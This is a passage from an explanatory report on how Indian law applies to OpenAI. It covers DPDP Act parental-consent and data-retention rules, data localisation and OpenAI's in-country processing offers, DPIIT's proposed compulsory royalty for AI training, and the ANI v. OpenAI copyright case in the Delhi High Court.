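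The parent would also have to be given a notice, available in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, with an itemised description of the data. This is easier for an online shop than for a chatbot, because OpenAI can list an email address and a date of birth but can't know in advance that a user will mention a condition such as epilepsy.

If a child enters a false date of birth, the law is less clear. The examples in the rules all involve a child who admits her age or a parent who opens the account. OpenAI may process data to confirm that a user is not a child, but the rules don't explain how certain it has to be, and the duty to obtain parental consent has no exception for a company that a child has deceived. The government can lower the age limit for a company whose handling of children's data it considers "verifiably safe", which would make teenage accounts much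 simpler for OpenAI.

The Act has no separate category for health data, so OpenAI would need the same kind of consent for the health details she typed in as for her email address. Doctors and clinics have exemptions from the parental consent requirement, but these don't cover a chatbot that gives medical advice. The Act also bans "tracking or behavioural monitoring" of children but doesn't define either term. A feature that remembers her earlier conversations might break this ban. Scanning her messages for signs of self-harm might too, although the rules exempt processing needed to keep harmful material away from children.

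Training models is a different purpose from answering a girl's question about symptoms. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for access to a user's contact list. Even if the user agrees, her consent doesn't cover the list, because the app doesn't need it to provide medical services. By the same reasoning, a parent's consent to ChatGPT answering questions would not let OpenAI train future models on the answers or the symptoms. OpenAI could state training as a separate purpose and ask for consent to it. The safest reading is that the parent would have to opt in and could refuse without the girl losing her account, since consent must be "unconditional" and involve a clear affirmative action.

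If the parent later withdraws consent or the family asks for deletion, OpenAI must stop processing the data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless it has a legal reason to keep it. The rules create such a reason by requiring every data fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, so that they are available for purposes such as national security and other legal functions of the state. MeitY gives the example of an online bookshop that must keep a customer's order details even after she deletes her account. Read literally, the rule would require OpenAI to keep the girl's medical questions for a year after she asked them, even if her parents objected immediately.

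The Act doesn't mention trained models. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which suggests that OpenAI could keep using a model it had trained on a user's data with her consent. But if that model could reproduce her details, she could argue that OpenAI had not erased them. The exceptions to erasure also refer to "any law for the time being in force" without specifying Indian law. This could matter to OpenAI, which has argued in an Indian copyright case that American law bars it from deleting data.

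OpenAI could send her conversation to the United States without official approval, because the Act allows transfers to any country the Indian government has not restricted. The government can also set conditions on giving the data to a foreign state or a body under its control. It had issued no such order when the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs the GDPR*. Such an order could put OpenAI in a difficult position if an American agency demanded the conversation.

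If the government designated OpenAI as a significant data fiduciary, it could, on a committee's recommendation, bar the company from transferring specified types of personal data, and the traffic data about their movement, out of India. If those types included health details, OpenAI would need to store the girl's conversation in India and run the model there too.

### From MeitY's request to local processing

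Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data within a country. With data residency, a company offers to store a customer's data in a chosen country but may still send it abroad for a model to process. With local processing, the model also runs on computers in that country.

The dispute over ChatGPT data became public in February 2025, during the visit in which OpenAI executives met Indian policy groups. According to Inc42, an unnamed source told Business Standard that MeitY had told OpenAI that it "needs to take a decision on the localisation of data of Indian citizens". The source said OpenAI made no commitment but assured the government that it shared its concerns and would soon present plans for storing data in India. This account rests on one person's description of private discussions. If it is accurate, MeitY was asking for something the DPDP Act did not yet require, because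 none of the Act was in force.

Three months later, in *Introducing data residency in Asia* (OpenAI, 2025), the company offered storage in India to new business and educational customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and to eligible developers who build on its models through its API. Enterprise and Edu customers could store conversations, uploaded files and custom versions of ChatGPT there. In November, *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (OpenAI, 2025) added that API customers needed approval for advanced data controls. It described their requests as "handled in-region", but OpenAI did not announce that it would run a model in India until a year later.

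That announcement came on 12 November 2026 and covered one model, GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (Rediff, 2026), a PTI report, said eligible API customers could now have text requests both processed and stored in India. The announcement did not cover ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI had let some ChatGPT business customers choose where its models ran, but only between the United States and Europe, according to an update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (OpenAI, 2025).

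| Product | Storage in India | Model running in India |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT accounts | Not in the announced offer | Not in the announced offer |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Optional for new workspaces | Not in the announced offer |
| API | Optional for eligible customers | GPT-6 Luna only, for eligible customers' text tasks |

Neither offer therefore covers personal ChatGPT accounts. If the girl in Pune used a new Edu workspace that her school had set up with Indian storage, OpenAI would store her conversation in India, though the model might run in another country. OpenAI's promise not to train on customers' data by default likewise covers the API and business plans but not personal accounts.

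### The case for keeping data in India and the case against

The state's first argument for storing data in India is that police or regulators investigating a crime may need a ChatGPT conversation quickly, and a foreign company can delay by pointing to the law of the country where it keeps its records. An Indian court can more easily reach data on Indian servers. The state also argues that local storage is more secure, because India has less control over who can copy or inspect information stored abroad, and a diplomatic dispute could cut off a service that Indian banks or hospitals depend on. Officials also see sovereignty at stake when foreign companies decide where to keep the private conversations of millions of citizens.

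The location of ChatGPT data does not alone determine who can access it. The 2025 data protection rules will let the Indian government demand information from a data fiduciary wherever it stores the data, and in security cases forbid the company to tell the user. Easier government access also creates a privacy risk for users. US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, including data stored in India.

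Companies' most obvious objection is cost. Storing text is fairly cheap, but running a large model locally takes expensive chips, and an AI company would need enough of them in India for every model it offered there. Customers who had to keep their data in the country might wait longer for new models or have fewer to choose from. Companies also argue that more data centres mean more places to defend, and that a ban on transfers stops them from keeping backups abroad or using a single security team to investigate attacks across countries. OpenAI lets some business customers hold their own encryption keys, which can protect stored data in any country.

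Small Indian firms would share some of these costs if they had to rebuild products that rely on foreign services. Takshashila Institution argued that rushed compliance with the January 2026 proposal would be hardest on small businesses and could create security weaknesses. It objected to the deadlines and unclear criteria, not to localisation in principle.

The case for localisation is stronger for narrow categories, such as payment records or defence information, than for everything people type into a chatbot. For those categories, the government can explain what it is protecting, and companies can plan around a definite list. The 2025 rules would let the government make such a list, but they don't limit its length.

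### What OpenAI's changes answer

OpenAI's options for storing and processing data in India go beyond what the DPDP Act requires of the company today, but would only partly prepare it for a localisation order. Storing data in India would not satisfy an order banning transfers if the model still ran abroad, and local processing for GPT-6 Luna would not help with data sent to any other model.

They don't fully meet MeitY's reported request either. The source spoke of data belonging to "Indian citizens", and most Indians who use ChatGPT do so through personal accounts. The timing of the May 2025 launch is consistent with OpenAI responding to the ministry, but OpenAI introduced the same option in Japan, Singapore and South Korea that day. Local processing also came to India around the same time as to Australia and Japan. This looks more like a product for business customers across the region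 than a concession to one government, though MeitY's pressure may have affected when India was included.

Processing data in India best suits the needs of banks and other regulated customers. Nitin Bawankule, OpenAI's head of enterprise for India, said some businesses had held back from relying fully on AI because their data could not leave India for processing, according to Rediff. Some of these needs come from rules that predate the DPDP Act and will remain in force because the Act preserves stricter limits on transfers in other laws. For example, since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. A bank with such duties can now use GPT-6 Luna for some text tasks without sending customers' details abroad, but it would still need to check that the service met its regulator's other conditions.

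## Copyright rules for AI training and OpenAI's case in the Delhi High Court

India's data protection law covers the personal details that OpenAI uses, but whether a company may copy books and news articles to train a model without a licence is a copyright question. The Copyright Act 1957 gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and developers have to copy works to train a model on them. The Act has no exception written for AI, but it allows "fair dealing" for a few purposes, such as "private or personal use, including research".

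In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright policy, set up a committee to consider whether the law should change. That December, in DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), the committee recommended letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access, in return for royalties. Seven months later a Delhi judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, which requires no payment.

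### Three answers

Most of the technology firms and associations the committee consulted wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis without a licence. They argue that a model learns statistical patterns from text and that copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts or patterns in it. No company can negotiate with every owner of material on the web, and small Indian startups would be the least able to. Models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright material would also reflect the biases of a narrower collection. Japan, Singapore and the European Union already allow some commercial data mining, so companies could train there instead. The committee also cited an economic argument that royalties on existing works would be a windfall, because their authors wrote them without expecting AI companies to pay.

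The content industry unanimously preferred voluntary licences, under which owners decide whether to sell and at what price. News broadcasters told the committee that chatbot summaries compete with the original reports, and that news earns money only for a short time. If an agency can't refuse permission, it loses most of its bargaining power. OpenAI has licensing agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde, and ANI, an Indian news agency, argued that Indian creators should not be left out of this market. These deals are good evidence that large publishers can sell licences, but not that a developer could reach the owners of millions of small websites.

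The committee rejected both an exception and voluntary licensing. It thought an exception would leave creators unpaid while they lost customers to AI products, and would eventually reduce the supply of human work. Letting owners opt out would not solve this, because many small creators would not know how, and authors often don't control the websites that carry their work. Owners also couldn't check whether developers had respected their choice unless the developers disclosed their training data in detail. Voluntary licensing, in its view, would favour companies that had already copied what they needed and let important owners hold out for high prices.

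The majority proposed a compulsory licence instead. Developers would get access without negotiating, and creators too small to bargain would still be paid. India already has compulsory licences for cover versions of songs and for radio and television broadcasts.

### How the compulsory licence would work

Under the committee's plan, OpenAI would first need lawful access to a work. It could copy an article that anyone can read online, but it would have to pay to get past a paywall and could not bypass technical locks. This condition would apply only to future training. Courts would judge earlier copying under the existing law.

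Once OpenAI had access to a work, the owner could not refuse to let OpenAI train on it. OpenAI would file a form describing its training data in general terms, such as whether it was text or music, news or fiction, and whether it came from social media or online libraries. The committee kept the form brief to limit paperwork and protect trade secrets.

OpenAI would pay nothing during training. Once it began earning money from a model, it would owe a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from that model each year. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and those affected could challenge it in court. Its members would include officials, outside experts, one representative of developers and one of copyright owners. DPIIT's committee did not propose a rate, but mentioned a case in which FM radio stations had to pay 2% of their advertising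 revenue. Developers who trained partly on their own material would pay proportionally less.

A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. It would divide the money between types of work according to developers' disclosures, then pass each share to an organisation representing that type. Creators would have to register their works with the organisation to be paid, but would not have to join it. Each organisation could divide its share equally between works or give more to those with larger audiences. Either method would be a rough approximation, because nobody can reliably measure how much a particular novel contributed to a large model.

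The duty to pay would also cover models trained before the law existed. The committee argued that new companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage to firms that had built successful products without paying. OpenAI would owe royalties on future revenue from these older models, and possibly on past revenue, since the committee did not set a starting date.

Nasscom, the main trade body for India's software industry, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial data mining by developers with lawful access to the material. Under its proposal, owners could opt out through a machine-readable notice for public web pages, or through contracts for material behind a login. Developers who unknowingly used an infringing source would have some protection.

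MeitY supported the majority, although the AI Governance Guidelines had favoured a text and data mining exception. The ministry asked for a minimum revenue below which companies would owe nothing. Most committee members thought this unnecessary because a startup with little revenue would pay little anyway.

### What OpenAI might pay

The royalty would depend on a rate that nobody has set. *Comments to the DPIIT on their GenAI* (Barooah, 2026), a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, gives the example of a 10% royalty on OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025, projected at $20 billion. OpenAI would pay $2 billion, or about $2 to each of a billion copyright owners if everyone had one work.

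The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which exceeds what a growing company earns in the year. Barooah himself called the 10% rate "hyper-unrealistic". He attributed his figure of "over a billion" owners to the committee, which had written "potentially a billion". The committee gave a source for the amount of data online but not for the number of people who own it.

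The example also divides the money among all owners, while the committee would pay only for registered works. The table below uses the same $20 billion, and adds the 2% radio rate and an illustrative total of 10 million registered works.

| Royalty rate | OpenAI's payment | Per work, if 1 billion share it | Per work, if 10 million share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 million | $0.40 | $40 |
| 10% | $2 billion | $2 | $200 |

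Other developers would pay into the same scheme, so creators could receive more than this. But each work would earn less as the scheme reached more creators, and a publisher with 100,000 registered articles could collect far more than a novelist with three books. Barooah therefore has reason to doubt that the scheme would compensate people for losing work to AI, even if $2 is not a reliable forecast.

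The royalty depends on revenue, not profit, so OpenAI would owe the full amount even in a year when it lost money. Barooah argued that such payments could push struggling AI companies to turn to larger ones.

### OpenAI's part in the consultation

The committee consulted OpenAI. An annex to DPIIT's paper lists the company alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian startups, but doesn't record what it said. The committee reported that most technology stakeholders wanted a copyright exception without an opt-out, while a small group would have accepted an opt-out. It did not say which group OpenAI belonged to. It cited an OpenAI statement to the US Copyright Office when discussing the industry's claim that training is fair use.

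The department then took public comments from 9 December 2025 to 6 February 2026, an extended deadline reported in Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*. No OpenAI filing on the plan appears to be public. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), OpenAI told the British government that the American approach had sustained US leadership in AI. That suggests what OpenAI might prefer in India, but the British proposal did not involve a compulsory royalty.

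In July 2025 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI according to the working paper, publicly asked for a clear text and data mining exception. It advised against relying too heavily on licences, as summarised in BSA's *India* (2025), and supported technical tools that would let owners express preferences about training. It filed again on the last day of the public consultation. OpenAI may have agreed with all of this, but an association with dozens of members can take positions that some of them would not have chosen.

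The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to the compulsory licence in more detail. Its *Response to Working Paper* does not name CCIA's members, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's view. CCIA wanted a text and data mining exception, which India could combine with an opt-out for public websites. It argued that a royalty on global revenue would work like a digital services tax and would charge companies for sales in countries where Indian copyright doesn't apply. It also considered it unfair to charge companies for business decisions made before the law existed, and warned that payments based on the number of registered works would encourage people to register worthless works.

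The objection to global revenue is strong because the committee did not explain why sales in Brazil, for example, should determine payments under Indian law. If other countries copied the plan, OpenAI could owe several royalties on the same sale. CCIA's prediction that developers would exclude Indian material to avoid paying is less convincing. The committee proposed a discount for a developer's own data, not for leaving out works by Indians, so a company that still trained on other people's copyrighted works might save nothing.

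Creators' groups also disliked the plan, but because the committee had offered them compensation without consent. The Indian Broadcasting & Digital Foundation and 15 other bodies called for "consent, credit and compensation", according to Indian Broadcasting World's *IBDF-led multi-body coalition bats for consent-led AI copyright rules* (2026). The consumer policy group CUTS preferred better disclosure, standard contracts and specialised arbitration. It warned in its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* that fixing a regulatory system too early could rule out more flexible solutions.

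### ANI's lawsuit

While the committee worked, the Delhi High Court was considering what existing law allowed. ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 for training the models behind ChatGPT on ANI's articles. OpenAI had blocked ANI's website from future training that October without admitting liability, according to Mondaq's *India's First GenAI Litigation and the Case for a Statutory Licensing Model*. OpenAI defended the earlier copying by citing Indian judgments that allowed limited reproduction even in commercial settings.

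OpenAI also argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it because its servers are abroad. In January 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI had also said it could not delete the training data, because American law required the company to preserve it while defending lawsuits there. If Indian courts accepted this argument, a copyright owner who won in Delhi might have to wait for the American cases to finish before OpenAI deleted the data.

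Justice Amit Bansal held 32 hearings in the case. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OPCO LLC* lists six main intervenors. Groups representing digital news publishers, the music industry and book publishers supported ANI, while the Broadband India Forum, Flux Labs and IGPP supported OpenAI.

On 24 July 2026 Bansal refused ANI's request for an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the trial ended. He found that OpenAI's temporary storage of ANI's articles engaged the right of reproduction but was fair dealing for private use and research. He also found that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers infringed its copyright. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* reports that he agreed with ANI that the court could hear the case even though OpenAI's servers were outside India.

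Bansal also gave policy reasons for refusing the injunction. He wrote that developing a large language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources (quoted in Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). He thought an injunction would harm both models being developed in India and millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free.

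Thyagarajan contrasts this with DPIIT's plan, under which developers would have to pay. The two positions partly overlap, because the committee had left open whether training infringes the current law and also considered it impractical to negotiate with every owner. Bansal's concern about cost is a good argument against voluntary licences, but a weaker one against a single compulsory licence that requires no payment until a product earns revenue. His order doesn't prevent Parliament from creating such a licence.

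The order affects how much OpenAI would gain from such a law. If unlicensed training infringes copyright, a compulsory licence would protect the company from lawsuits and from copyright owners who refuse to license their work. If training is already fair dealing, the licence would mainly be a new expense.

The findings are provisional and do not bind the court when it decides the case after trial. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes, however, that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have more influence than their formal status suggests. Officials and companies could rely on this one for years if the trial is slow.

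ANI appealed, and on 15 September the court asked OpenAI to respond. ANI's main argument, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), is that India has "fair dealing", not "fair use". American fair use is open-ended, so a judge can apply it to a new technology by weighing several factors. Indian fair dealing covers only the purposes listed in the Act. ANI therefore has a serious argument that training a commercial product for millions of customers is not "private or personal use", even if the work involves research.

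On 21 November, OpenAI challenged the other half of the ruling. It asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bansal had applied Indian law because OpenAI accessed ANI's content from India. OpenAI replied that access alone does not breach copyright. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December.

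OpenAI had already won on fair dealing, but a victory on this point would protect it if ANI's appeal succeeded. It would also mean that a startup that trained its model in Bengaluru could face a copyright claim that OpenAI avoided by training in the United States, which would give Indian developers a reason to move their training abroad. Parliament could reduce this difference by tying a royalty to sales of AI products in India, but DPIIT's committee acknowledged that copyright owners might struggle to enforce payment when both the developer and the training were outside the country.

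The committee's second paper is meant to address whether AI output can have copyright, who its author would be and who is liable when it infringes someone else's work. The government had promised the paper by February 2026, but the committee had yet to prepare it in early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The compulsory licence proposed in the first paper would require an amendment to the Copyright Act.
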